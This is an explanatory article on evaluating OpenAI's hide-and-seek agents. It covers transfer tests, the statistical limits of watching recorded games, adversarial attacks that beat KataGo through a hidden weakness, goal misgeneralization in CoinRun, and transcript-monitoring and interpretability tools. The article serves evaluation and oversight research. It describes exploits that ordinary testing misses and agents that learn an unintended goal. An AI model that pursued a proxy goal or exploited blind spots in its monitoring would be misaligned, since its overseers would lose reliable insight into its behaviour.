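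The policy therefore doesn't depend on exact numbers of hiders and objects, probably in part because the network isn't built for a fixed number of objects. But these games had the same goal and the same opponents, so they couldn't show whether the agents had learned anything useful outside hide-and-seek.

### How the five tests worked

OpenAI proposed five new tasks, which it calls "domain-specific intelligence tests", because reward, ratings and statistics such as object movement can leave it unclear what agents have learned. The tasks keep the actions, the observations and most of the objects from hide-and-seek.

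| Test | Task | Result of training on hide-and-seek first |
|---|---|---|
| Lock and Return | Find a box among six random rooms, lock it and go back to the starting point | Slightly better than both comparison networks |
| Sequential Lock | Lock four boxes in an order the agent has to discover, using ramps to get between three rooms without doors | Slightly better than both |
| Construction from Blueprint | Put a box on each of one to four marked sites in an open room | Slightly better than both |
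| Shelter Construction | Build a shelter around a fixed cylinder with three long boxes and five cubes | Same final reward as an untrained network, but slightly slower learning |
| Object Counting | Watch six boxes disappear to the left or right behind a wall, and predict how many went each way | Slightly worse than a curiosity-trained network |

For every test except Object Counting, the researchers did the following:

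1. They took a network trained on hide-and-seek.
2. They reset the final layer of the policy network and of the value network to random numbers.
3. They trained the network on the new task by reinforcement learning.
4. They compared it with a network that started from random weights, and with one trained first on the novelty reward of count-based exploration.

They repeated this with three random seeds, so the runs differed only in their random numbers. They used six seeds for Construction from Blueprint, where results varied more between runs.

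Because step 2 randomizes the layer that chooses the actions, even an expert fort builder starts the new task by acting more or less aimlessly. The tests therefore measure whether the remaining layers give the agent a head start. They don't show what a trained hider would have done in the new room with its network unchanged.

Hide-and-seek training gave the agents only a small head start. Baker and colleagues report that hide-and-seek agents learned faster and reached a higher final reward on three of the five tests, but OpenAI's post says the training "does not drastically improve performance or convergence time". Three runs are too few to establish a slight difference. By the usual formula, a 90% confidence interval for the average of three runs extends about 1.7 standard deviations on each side. More runs might reverse some of the slight differences, but they are much less likely to reveal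 a large benefit that the first three missed.

Success on a test doesn't always require the ability it was designed to measure. In Sequential Lock, each box can be locked only when its turn comes, so the agent has to find the order by trying boxes. This takes seven attempts on average if the agent remembers perfectly which boxes failed, and ten if it picks an unlocked box at random each time. The difference matters because an attempt may involve climbing into another room, but an agent with a poor memory could still do better than one with a good memory if it is better at using ramps.

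### Fort builders that gained nothing on the shelter test

The Shelter Construction result is the most surprising, given the recorded games. Hiders had spent hundreds of millions of episodes in an arena where building forts helped them win. Yet when OpenAI trained the same network to put boxes around a cylinder, it performed no better in the end than a network that had never moved a box, and it took slightly longer to reach that level. Based on watching the games, OpenAI still maintains that the agent has a "latent skill" for building shelters, but concludes that the agent can't use it in other contexts after a small amount of training.

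The two tasks are less alike than they sound. In the main arena, hiders build a fort around themselves, often with teammates, and can use existing walls and doorways. In the test, a single agent has to enclose something else in an open room. OpenAI's closest variant of hide-and-seek had no teammates or walls, and hiders in it used boxes as moving shields and never built forts. An agent from the main arena may have had plenty of practice at blocking doorways but very little at building a complete enclosure alone.

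The test is also easier for a beginner than hide-and-seek. At each step, the simulator draws lines from the outer walls towards the cylinder and deducts reward for every line that reaches it. If 100 lines reach the bare cylinder and the agent's first box blocks 20 of them, the penalty immediately falls by a fifth. In hide-and-seek, a half-built fort may earn no reward, because a seeker can walk around it. The untrained network gets step-by-step guidance that the hiders never had, so earlier experience has less to add.

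If both networks came close to the best possible score, their equal final rewards would be weak evidence of what either could do at the start. Learning speed is better evidence, because even on an easy task, an agent that can already drag a box to a chosen spot should need less practice. The hide-and-seek agents needed no less practice.

### Reading the agents' memory

In Object Counting, unlike in the other tests, the agent does nothing. The researchers hold it in place while six boxes slide behind a wall, each to the left or the right. They freeze the policy network's weights so it can't learn anything new. Then they train a small classifier to read the state of the LSTM, the network's memory, and predict how many boxes went each way, long after the last one has disappeared. A classifier used like this is called a *probe*, and researchers also use probes to study other game-playing networks.

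The researchers wanted to find out whether the agents have a sense of *object permanence*, which in humans and animals means understanding that an object still exists when it is out of sight. A classifier can do fairly well on this test by guessing. If each box is equally likely to go either way, always answering three and three is right 31% of the time. Even an LSTM with random weights retains some information about its recent inputs. The researchers therefore trained the same kind of classifier on a frozen random network as a baseline.

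A good score would show that the memory holds the count in a form that a small classifier can extract. It wouldn't show that the policy ever uses the count to choose an action. A poor score has several possible explanations:

- The network never registered the boxes' movement.
- It registered the movement but lost the information before the classifier needed it.
- It kept the information in a form too complicated for the classifier to read.
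- It remembers what matters in hide-and-seek, such as where a seeker went, but not how many boxes lie on each side.

The last possibility is plausible because boxes slide on their own in the test, which never happens in hide-and-seek. Agents also rarely have any reason to count boxes in the game.

*Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) examines how a score can mislead about object permanence. The researchers built artificial test-takers with known abilities. Some, called Achilles heel agents, have object permanence but are weak at something else. Others, called fraudsters, appear to have it but don't. To tell them apart, the researchers added simple control tasks that don't require object permanence. A control for Object Counting could ask for the same count while the boxes were still in view. If the classifier failed there too, the problem would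 be in counting or in reading the memory, not in object permanence.

Researchers can also test object permanence by watching what an agent does. *Learning Generalizable Visual Representations via Interactive Gameplay* (2019) trained agents on cache, a game like hide-and-seek in which one agent hides an object and another looks for it. The researchers showed a seeker the object, forced the seeker to turn away and made the object vanish. Four steps later, the seeker was more likely than a control agent to turn back towards where the object had been. The difference was statistically significant but tiny, at 0.08 in log-odds. If the control agent turned that way half the time, the seeker would do so 52% of the time. Still, the result suggests that what the seeker remembered affected its actions, which Object Counting can't show.

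### Which abilities grew with training?

Baker and colleagues also ran the tests on policies saved at each of the six stages. Scores rose from stage to stage on only some of the tests, though they should have risen on all of them if every new strategy had built on general abilities.

On Lock and Return, the stage 6 policy did 20% better than the stage 1 policy, and the researchers conclude that the agents' memory for navigation improved with training. The improvement may have little to do with the strategies themselves, because by stage 6 the agents had practiced navigating in more than 450 million games in arenas with changing rooms.

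On Object Counting, the stage 1 policy did best and later policies lost the ability. OpenAI doesn't give a firm reason, but the demands of the game may explain it. At stage 1 the agents only chase and run away, so they benefit from keeping track of things that move out of sight, while a hider in a finished fort has less need to. *Visual Hide and Seek* found something similar in a different simulator, where agents with an advantage over their opponents learned less useful representations of what they saw than agents that had to make up for a weakness. The agents' memory is also limited, and training may have filled it with other information.

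So a falling score on Object Counting doesn't mean an agent is getting worse at the game. When comparing different curiosity rewards, Baker and colleagues say that performance on this test may not reflect skill.

Scores on the two construction tests were unrelated to stage. Agents at stage 1 haven't learned to build anything, and they begin building at stage 2. If that practice had given the network a reusable building skill, agents from stage 2 onwards should have been better at placing boxes on a blueprint or around a cylinder. They weren't, so the small advantage that hide-and-seek agents had on Construction from Blueprint probably came from something they learned before they built their first fort, possibly something as basic as encoding the positions of boxes and walls.

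### Entangled skills, narrow skills or a poor test

OpenAI blames the mixed results on skills that are "entangled and difficult to fine-tune". If this is right, the network can build shelters, but the weights involved also affect other behavior, so a short period of retraining can't isolate the skill and adapt it to a new task. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents did better on tests where they could reuse what the network had learned about representing the arena, and gained nothing on tests where they would have had to reuse a skill.

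Difficulty with fine-tuning could explain the result on the shelter test, but not the low score on Object Counting. In Object Counting the agent never acts, so it needs no skill, and nobody retrains its policy. An entangled memory might still be harder for a small classifier to read.

OpenAI didn't measure entanglement in the agents' networks, so the explanation is inferred from the difference between the agents' behavior in the games and in the tests. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) shows that a network can have this kind of internal problem even when its output is correct. It compared two networks that draw the same picture of a skull, one from an open-ended search called Picbreeder and the other trained conventionally to reproduce the finished image. The conventionally trained network had split single concepts into separate pieces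 and mixed up features that should have been independent. If hide-and-seek agents have the same problem, they may have learned to drag a box to a doorway and a ramp to the edge as separate skills, with no general ability to put an object in a chosen place. However, Kumar and colleagues studied small image networks, and they present the wider claim as a hypothesis.

Retraining can also destroy a skill before the agent gets a chance to use it. In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) gave a simulated robot arm four jobs to do in a row. The arm had already learned the last two, but it forgot them while learning the first two and ended up doing about as well as an arm trained from scratch. When the researchers repeated the retraining with a penalty for departing from the old actions in situations the arm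 could already handle, it completed all four jobs in 80% of attempts.

Someone who saw only the first result might have concluded that the arm's earlier training had taught it nothing useful. The shelter test could have been misleading in the same way. With a random final layer, the agent wanders at first, and the early updates adjust the whole network to suit wandering. The agent may lose any skill it had at closing the last gap in a wall before it has a wall to close. This is close to OpenAI's explanation, since training on one situation damages behaviour in another only if both depend on some of the same weights. It is also a criticism of the test, because the training it involves may erase the skills it is supposed to measure.

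Long training may also make a network slower to learn anything new. *AltNet* (2025) defines this *plasticity loss* as improving less effectively than a freshly initialised network, as the hide-and-seek agents did on the shelter test. Its cause is still unknown. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, found it most pronounced early in training, in simulated control tasks with a different learning algorithm. Plasticity loss can't fully explain the hide-and-seek results, because the same agents learned faster than untrained networks on three other tests, but it could have cancelled out a small benefit from earlier training on the shelter test.

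The simplest alternative is that the agents never had a general building skill. They may have learned to block openings only when they were hiders, seekers were about to start moving and there were walls nearby. The scores by stage favour this explanation but don't settle it, because if the skill were entangled, the agents would be equally unable to use it at every stage after the second, and their scores would be just as flat.

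A researcher could tell these explanations apart by keeping the trained hider's final layer and changing hide-and-seek one feature at a time. Removing the inner walls, then the teammates, then the seekers would show when the hider stops building. Another version could replace the cylinder with a teammate that can't move. A hider is penalized when a seeker sees its teammate, so a policy with a flexible building skill might put boxes around the teammate without any retraining. If the hider built well in these games but gained nothing on the original shelter test, the problem would be the retraining. If it stopped building as soon as the doorways disappeared, its skill was narrow. Baker and colleagues don't report such tests.

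OpenAI's *Environment generation code for Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* includes several saved policies and four of the five tests, all but Object Counting. Its instructions explain how to play the policies but not how to retrain them, so outsiders repeating the transfer tests would need their own training program.

The tests left the OpenAI team unsure what the agents had learned. Igor Mordatch told Quanta Magazine that the agents' behaviour seemed humanlike, but that it was "not actually clear" whether their knowledge was organised the way a human's is. The shelter test supports his doubt, because a person who had barricaded hundreds of doorways would probably start building around the cylinder with some idea of what to do.

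Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, asked the magazine whether such work is meant to imitate evolution's ability to fit a creature to "one particular niche" or the ability of humans and higher animals to solve problems they have never seen. These tests suggest that the hide-and-seek agents are closer to creatures fitted to a niche. They coped with more hiders and boxes because the game was still the one they had adapted to, but their experience helped little when the goal changed.

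OpenAI expected skills to become more general if agents had to use them in more varied situations. DeepMind's *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) gives that idea some support. Its agents trained in XLand, a simulated space with a vast range of worlds, goals and opponents. They showed broad ability on tasks that the researchers had held back from training, and adapted quickly when retrained on complex tasks unlike those they had practised. DeepMind's training process also differed from OpenAI's, with each generation of agents learning partly from the best agent of the previous one, so the variety of tasks may not fully explain the results.

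## What watching games can and cannot establish

Hiders repeatedly built forts in their games, but this practice gave them no advantage on the shelter test. The two findings are compatible because viewers tend to infer more from a recording than it can establish.

One recorded game is enough to prove that the environment allows a behaviour and that the policy produced it at least once. For example, a single recording of a seeker riding a box to a fort would have shown OpenAI's researchers that ramp defence wasn't the last strategy. Recordings are much weaker evidence about other things viewers usually want to know: how common a behaviour is, what else the policy might do, what it is responding to, and whether a word like "defending" accurately describes the behaviour.

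### How much 1,000 games can miss

Suppose a researcher watches 1,000 games of one checkpoint and sees no exploit. If each game has the same probability $p$ of containing one, independently of the others, the chance that $n$ games contain none is $(1-p)^n$. At the usual 95% confidence level, the researcher can rule out any rate for which that chance is below 5%. The highest rate still allowed therefore satisfies

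$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 games without the exploit, it could still occur in 0.3% of games, or about 3,000 of the next million. This estimate comes from a statistical rule called the rule of three.

The researcher will probably miss rarer behaviour. If something happens once in 10,000 games, the chance of seeing it in 1,000 games is $1 - 0.9999^{1000}$, or about 9.5%. For a 95% chance, the researcher would have to watch about 30,000 games, which takes 500 hours at one minute per game.

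The training run that Benson describes was far larger, with nearly 500 million games in five days. A behaviour that occurred once in every 10,000 games throughout the run would have happened nearly 50,000 times, or about once every nine seconds. Training adjusts the policy using all these games, so it can strengthen a rare trick long before anyone watches a game that contains it.

The bound from the rule of three also applies only to the checkpoint the researcher watched, in the same mix of arenas, and only to exploits a viewer would recognise. A thousand games from the fort-building stage provide no evidence about what seekers do 300 million games later.

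Seeing an exploit once doesn't show how often it happens. One case in 1,000 games is compatible with any rate from about 0.0025% to 0.56%, by the standard 95% interval. Nobody can calculate even that range if the number of games watched is unknown, as it is for OpenAI's clip of hiders running away for good.

### Weaknesses that ordinary opponents don't expose

Watching more games makes observers more likely to see rare events, but self-play games contain only the situations that the current opponents create. If hiders have a weakness that no current seeker exploits, it could go unnoticed no matter how many of these games observers watch.

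One remedy is to choose the starting situations instead of drawing them at random. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested this at DeepMind on a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand. The simulation ran on MuJoCo, as hide-and-seek did. The typical trained agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing needed more than 300,000 episodes, more than the agent's entire training, for a 95% chance of seeing even one fall.

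The researchers instead trained a second network to predict from the starting posture whether the agent would fall. The finished agent fell too rarely to provide examples, so they trained the network on records of earlier versions, which fell more often. They then drew many starting postures, ran only the one with the highest predicted risk of a fall, and repeated this until the agent fell. This typically took about 33 episodes. The expected search time dropped from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

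Guided search can also estimate how often failures happen in ordinary use. The tester picks dangerous postures more often than chance would, then gives each fall proportionally less weight. Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 episodes to get within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time, compared with 510,000 for random testing.

The method assumes that earlier agents fail in ways related to the final agent's failures. That may hold for a hider that sometimes leaves a gap in its fort, since earlier hiders presumably leave more gaps. It doesn't hold for box surfing, because early seekers never surf, so their games contain no examples to learn from. The method also needs a definition of failure that a program can check. A fall is easy to define by the height of the head, and a ramp outside the play area would also be easy to define, but nobody can write a test for an exploit they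 haven't thought of.

Another remedy is to train an opponent only to beat one fixed policy. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, did this with KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by self-play, as the hide-and-seek agents did, and plays far better than the best humans. The researchers trained an attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo itself.

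The attacker beat KataGo in more than 97% of games when KataGo played at a superhuman setting, and in 72% when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. Yet the attacker loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring, which KataGo fails to anticipate. Human experts have learned to use the trick without a computer's help.

Someone who watched KataGo's ordinary games would have seen superb play. KataGo's developer has suggested that the network uses a local rule to judge whether a group of stones is safe, and that this rule fails on large rings. A commenter in the online discussion *Go has been un-solved* estimates that a simple rule like this would work in more than 99.9% of cases. If so, it would have failed so rarely that training was unlikely to replace it and viewers were unlikely to notice it.

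Attempts to fix KataGo show how hard it is to confirm that such a weakness is gone. Its developers began starting a small fraction of its practice games from positions with rings already on the board. By May 2023, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the program beat the original attacker in 94.1% of 2,000 games even without searching ahead, so the fix had mostly worked against the known attack.

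Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new attackers against this repair and two others.

| Repair | Original attacker | Newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from positions with rings | Never won | Won up to 92% of games |
| Nine rounds of training defender and attacker in turn | Rarely won | Won up to 90% |
| A different type of network, the vision transformer | Won 2.5% | Won 78% |

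The attacker in the first row needed only 8% of the computing power used for the defended program. The repairs did make attacks harder, and several attackers became much weaker when the defender searched more positions. In the second row, for instance, the attacker's win rate fell to 42% at the highest search setting. Most of the successful attacks still used rings, but one used a new trick that led KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. The third repair is also evidence against the idea that KataGo's original type of network caused the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself, because a program has little incentive to explore against an opponent with the same strength and way of reasoning.

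Researchers could test hide-and-seek agents in the same way by freezing one of OpenAI's trained hiders and training new seekers against it. If a seeker won nearly every game, that would prove the hider had a weakness, but not that ordinary seekers would find it. A failed attack would prove much less, because the attacker's training might have failed. Three of the nine defenders in the second row looked unusually robust until the final attacker beat them too, and Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck in training.

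### Different rules that produce the same games

Even a complete record of a policy's games can leave unclear what the policy is responding to. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed this with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, and the agent became very good at reaching it. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end.

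"Get the coin" and "go right" produced the same behaviour in every training level, so watching those levels could not show which rule the agent had learned. A third rule, "go to the wall", also fitted. When the researchers tested it by making the wall passable, the agent went through and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. But its value network gave its highest predictions just before the wall, so that network had learned a different cue from the network that chose the agent's actions, even though the two were trained together on the same games.

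A changed test can also mislead if it has no baseline. In *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent still collected the coin in 59.13% of levels after the researchers had moved it, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. An agent on its way to the end of a level often runs into the coin by accident, so the trained agent's score alone is weak evidence that it was usually looking for the coin. Its small lead over the baseline could come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

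Varying the training levels can remove the ambiguity if it separates the goal from its usual location. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made the agent much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find coins placed anywhere. But in a maze game where a mouse looks for cheese, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over quite a large area before the agent stopped relying on the cheese's usual location.

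The same problem arises with a hider that drags a ramp to the edge of the arena and locks it. It might be following any of these rules:

- keep ramps far from the fort;
- put ramps at the edge and lock them;
- clear away any ramp that stands where the team is about to build.

A researcher could probably eliminate the third rule by watching enough ordinary recordings, since ramps often start somewhere else. The first two rules are harder to tell apart because the edge is usually far from the fort. A researcher could test them in an arena where the best room for a fort is at the edge and an unlocked ramp sits just outside that room, along the same edge.

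| Rule | What the hider should do in this arena |
|---|---|
| Keep ramps far from the fort | Drag the ramp to a distant part of the edge and lock it there |
| Put ramps at the edge and lock them | Lock the ramp where it stands, beside the fort |
| Clear the building site | Leave the ramp alone, since it isn't in the way |

The second rule would fail badly here, because a seeker can climb a locked ramp. Since the rooms vary, hiders may have met similar layouts in training, and losing those games would have pushed them towards the first rule. It is unknown whether this happened often enough to affect what they learned.

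This test also needs a baseline, because a hider that ignores the ramp may never have seen it or may have run out of time. The researcher should also run games in which the ramp starts in the middle of the floor, since a hider that has learned ramp defence normally moves a ramp that starts there. The hider must also be able to observe the change. Making the walls too high for any ramp would be a poor test, because the hider's observations give no information about wall height.

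### What words such as "defend" and "build" add

A recording of fort building shows spheres pushing boxes into a gap. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* states that agents "intentionally change their environment to suit their needs". From the recording, "change their environment" is easier to justify than "intentionally" or "needs".

"Tool use" is among the easier claims to check by watching games. Baker and colleagues cite *Animal Tool Behavior* by Robert Shumaker, Kristina Walkup and Benjamin Beck (2011), a standard catalogue of tool use in animals, but don't apply its definition. In outline, an animal uses a tool when it uses an external object to change the form, position or condition of itself or something else. The animal must hold or handle the object before or during use and be responsible for orienting it effectively.

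A seeker meets this definition when it drags a ramp to a wall and climbs it, or when it rides a box. A hider that locks a ramp at the edge doesn't, because it puts the ramp out of use instead of using it to change something else. Forts are borderline because they qualify only if being out of sight counts as a changed condition. The definition doesn't require intention or understanding, so a recording can support the claim that an agent used a tool without supporting the claim that it did so intentionally.

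In 1894 the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule, now known as Morgan's canon, that observers shouldn't explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would account for it. His example was his dog Tony, who could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched Tony learn the trick gradually after first lifting the latch by chance, but a visitor who saw only the result might have thought that Tony understood latches. Training the hide-and-seek agents also strengthened actions that had succeeded by chance. By Morgan's rule, a viewer shouldn't credit a hider with foreseeing a seeker's climb if a learned habit of moving ramps would explain the same game.

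The canon has a weakness, because the lower explanation isn't always more probable. If hiders dealt sensibly with ramps in many unfamiliar arenas, explaining each success by a separate habit would soon require more assumptions than crediting them with a general grasp of what ramps do. Morgan later added that the canon allows a higher explanation when independent evidence supports it.

Showing only selected recordings makes it more tempting to describe the agents generously. Baker and colleagues say they picked the snapshots in their picture strips to "showcase" each strategy. In one strip from the quadrant arena, one hider brings the ramp into the room while the other drags a box out of a corner and passes it to its teammate. They call this "evidence of sophisticated coordination". It may be, but the hider with the box might have let go of it for some other reason, and its teammate might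 have taken it because it was the nearest one. Among millions of games, some will look like teamwork by luck. Publishing a random sample of games alongside the chosen ones would let readers judge how typical the pass was. *Adversarial policies in Go* at least states that the games it displays are not a random selection.

Still, correct predictions can justify an interpretive word. If the pass was coordination, hiders should let go of boxes more often when a teammate is well placed to take them, and anyone with enough recordings could count the cases. If moving ramps is defence, hiders should start doing it in training only after seekers have learned to climb them. They did, which supports calling it defence in the sense that thorns defend a plant, since the behaviour spread because of its effect on attackers. It doesn't show that a hider represents the threat while dragging the ramp.

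Langosco and colleagues calculated the probability that a recorded path through a small grid was goal-directed. They compared the explanation that an agent was trying to reach some square with the explanation that a mechanism was producing moves without any goal. They averaged over the possible goals and the possible mechanisms to see which explanation made the path more likely. The probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for a path that led efficiently to the wrong square, and 0.07 for a path on which the agent got stuck after a change of starting point.

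The method therefore distinguishes an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal from one that no longer acts competently. But it needs a list of possible goals, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. Langosco and colleagues also say that the method doesn't naturally fit games with several agents, so it can't yet establish what hiders are doing.

### Machine reading and forecasts of rare behaviour

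Researchers who study AI systems based on language models now face the same excess of recordings. According to *Analyzing long agent transcripts*, a single transcript, or record of such a system at work, can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The research organisation Transluce built a program called Docent that uses language models to summarise, group and search transcripts. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing Docent*, describe it as a way to find broken tasks and unexpected behaviour in minutes. Transluce says that some users also monitor reinforcement learning runs with it.

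Machine reading mainly makes rare exploits easier to find, because software can go through every game instead of 1,000. But most of the games it flags can still be false alarms, even if it is usually right. Suppose an exploit occurs once in 10,000 games, and the software catches every case but also wrongly flags 1% of ordinary games. In a million games it would flag 100 real cases and about 10,000 false ones, so someone would still have to check the flagged games. Transluce's *Docent Agent* makes checking easier by citing the runs behind each claim.

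A speaker from Transluce notes in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* that people find it hard to agree on what counts as a behaviour such as sycophancy. Docent turns a loose description into a detailed decision procedure, which a language model applies to each transcript to measure how common the behaviour is. For hide-and-seek, the procedure might define ramp defence as moving a ramp at least 3 metres away from the eventual fort before the seekers are released. Others could dispute that definition, but they would know what was being counted. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, a similar tool, lets users check its results against human-labelled examples.

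Machine reading helps less with ambiguity. *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that transcripts can show why an agent failed as well as how often. Language-model agents often write down their plans and reasons, which are some evidence, though not proof, of what they were responding to. A hide-and-seek log contains only positions, movements and actions. Reading more of these logs can't show how a hider would behave in an arena where it has never played, or what a differently trained opponent could make it do.

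Forecasting can help study behaviour too rare to appear in a sample of practical size. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) first measure the probability that a given request makes a language model do something unwanted. This probability can be well above zero even if the model behaves properly on the first try. They then extrapolate from the highest probabilities in a sample of requests to the highest one expected in a much larger set.

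In hide-and-seek, a starting arena could take the place of a request. The agents choose actions partly at random, so a researcher could play the same arena many times and measure how often it leads to a behavior such as throwing a ramp. Jones and colleagues found that the logarithm of the highest probability in a sample shrinks by a roughly constant factor each time the sample grows by the same multiple. The following example shows how the forecast would work, using invented numbers.

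| Number of arenas | Chance of a thrown ramp in the most dangerous one | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 ($10^{-4}$) | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 ($10^{-3}$) | Measured |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 180 ($10^{-2.25}$) | Forecast |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 50 ($10^{-1.69}$) | Forecast |

Each tenfold increase cuts the exponent by a quarter. Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the sample. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth.

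The method would take more computation in hide-and-seek. Jones and colleagues could often calculate the probability of a particular answer directly from the language model, whereas a researcher would have to play an arena tens of thousands of times to measure a chance of 1 in 10,000. They also need to know which behaviour to look for, and they assume that later requests come from the same source as the sample. Forecasting therefore helps only when a behaviour is missed because it is rare. A forecast based on KataGo's ordinary games could not have accounted for an opponent trained to build rings.

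## Evidence from inside the networks of game-playing agents

A recording shows what a policy did, but different rules could have produced the same actions. Researchers can also study the numbers a network computes between receiving an observation and choosing an action. Searches found no published analysis of this kind for the hide-and-seek policies. OpenAI came closest with its Object Counting test, in which it trained a classifier on the agents' memory.

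Outsiders have the material for such an analysis because OpenAI's code release includes trained weights. A researcher can load a policy, record its internal activity at every time step and change that activity in the middle of a game. However, the four labelled checkpoints that the MOHBA team sorted stop at ramp defence, and OpenAI reports no box surfing in the quadrant arena. Anyone who wants to study surfing would have to check whether another released policy does it, or train a new one.

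Other game-playing networks have had much more attention, and the results give some idea of what researchers could learn about hide-and-seek.

### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) asked whether its network still contains ideas that human players use. AlphaZero normally combines the network with a search through possible future moves, but they studied the network alone.

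They started with concepts that a program can calculate from a position, such as whether the player to move is in check or still has both bishops. Some came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, and the researchers coded 116 others themselves. For each concept, they ran up to 100,000 positions from human games through the network and recorded the activity at one of its 20 layers. They then trained a *linear probe* to predict the concept from that activity. A linear probe multiplies each internal number $z_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results:

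$$g(z) = w_1z_1 + w_2z_2 + \dots + b$$

For a yes-or-no concept, another function turns the sum into a probability. The researchers tested each probe on 30,000 new positions and repeated the procedure for every layer and for many checkpoints. This showed where in the network and when in training a concept became readable.

A probe this simple can't do much chess reasoning of its own, but it might still succeed because the concept is easy to read from the board itself, or because any large network would make it readable. McGrath and colleagues therefore trained the same probes on the raw description of the board and on a network with random weights. They also tried random labels, which the probes couldn't predict at all.

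Many concepts could be read from the trained network, but much less well from the baselines. The scores typically stayed low until about 32,000 training steps. After that, they rose steeply with depth over roughly the first ten layers and then levelled off.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion and one of the study's co-authors, compared games between checkpoints before he had seen the other results. He judged that AlphaZero understood the value of pieces crudely at 16,000 training steps and solidly at 32,000, and that it later got better at judging attacks on the king. The order was similar in the internal analysis, with piece value first and king safety and mobility later. So a viewer can learn a lot from games alone, at least with decades of experience, but nobody had comparable experience of hide-and-seek in a world where players can push themselves along in mid-air.

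McGrath and colleagues point out that probing methods like theirs show correlation but not causation. They could read one Stockfish concept, *imbalance* (the mix of pieces on each side), from early layers but not from the last one, and it contributed almost nothing to AlphaZero's assessment of positions. They also searched automatically for patterns that nobody had named in advance, and most of those they found in the later layers remain unexplained.

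### Looking for ideas that nobody has named

Nobody on OpenAI's team had thought of box surfing, so a probe for a known concept would not have helped them find it. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find ideas that chess players didn't already have.

They made use of AlphaZero's search, which produces a preferred line of play from each position as well as lines that it rates lower. They looked for a set of weights $v$ that gives the preferred line a score at least as high as the worse line's after every move:

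$$\min \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v\cdot z_t^{+} \ \ge\ v\cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for all } t$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the network's activity $t$ moves into the better and the worse line. Minimising $\lVert v\rVert_1$, the sum of the weights' absolute values, keeps most of the weights at zero. Each $v$ is a candidate concept, and the researchers could use it to find other positions where the same idea seemed to apply.

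Schut and colleagues kept a candidate concept only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from example positions and then apply it to new ones. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then discarded 27.1% of the remainder because human games accounted for those too well.

Finally, four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying and in 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved, one from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12 and another only from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15.

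Four players are a small sample, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. Schut and colleagues also acknowledge that studying the solutions may have primed the players to look for counterintuitive moves in general. Still, the method found useful patterns without anyone describing them first.

The method would need changes to work on hide-and-seek, because the agents don't search and so produce no better and worse lines of play to compare. A researcher could perhaps restart a game many times from one saved moment and compare the high-scoring continuations with the low-scoring ones. The result would again be a set of weights and some examples, and someone would have to watch the examples to work out what they had in common.

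More recent work uses *sparse autoencoders*, networks that re-express another network's activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, applied them to an agent that sorts shapes into buckets under one of two hidden rules. The agent can learn which rule applies only by trying an informative move and seeing whether the game accepts it. The extracted features reflected this structure. However, the researchers already knew both rules, which made the features much easier to interpret than those of an unknown exploit would be.

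### Information in a network and information it uses

As with Object Counting, information that a probe can read from a network need not affect what the agent does.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a seeker's memory contains two numbers, $a$ and $b$. Both are 1 when a locked ramp is nearby and −1 when it isn't. The probability that the seeker heads for the ramp depends only on $a$:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-4a}}$$

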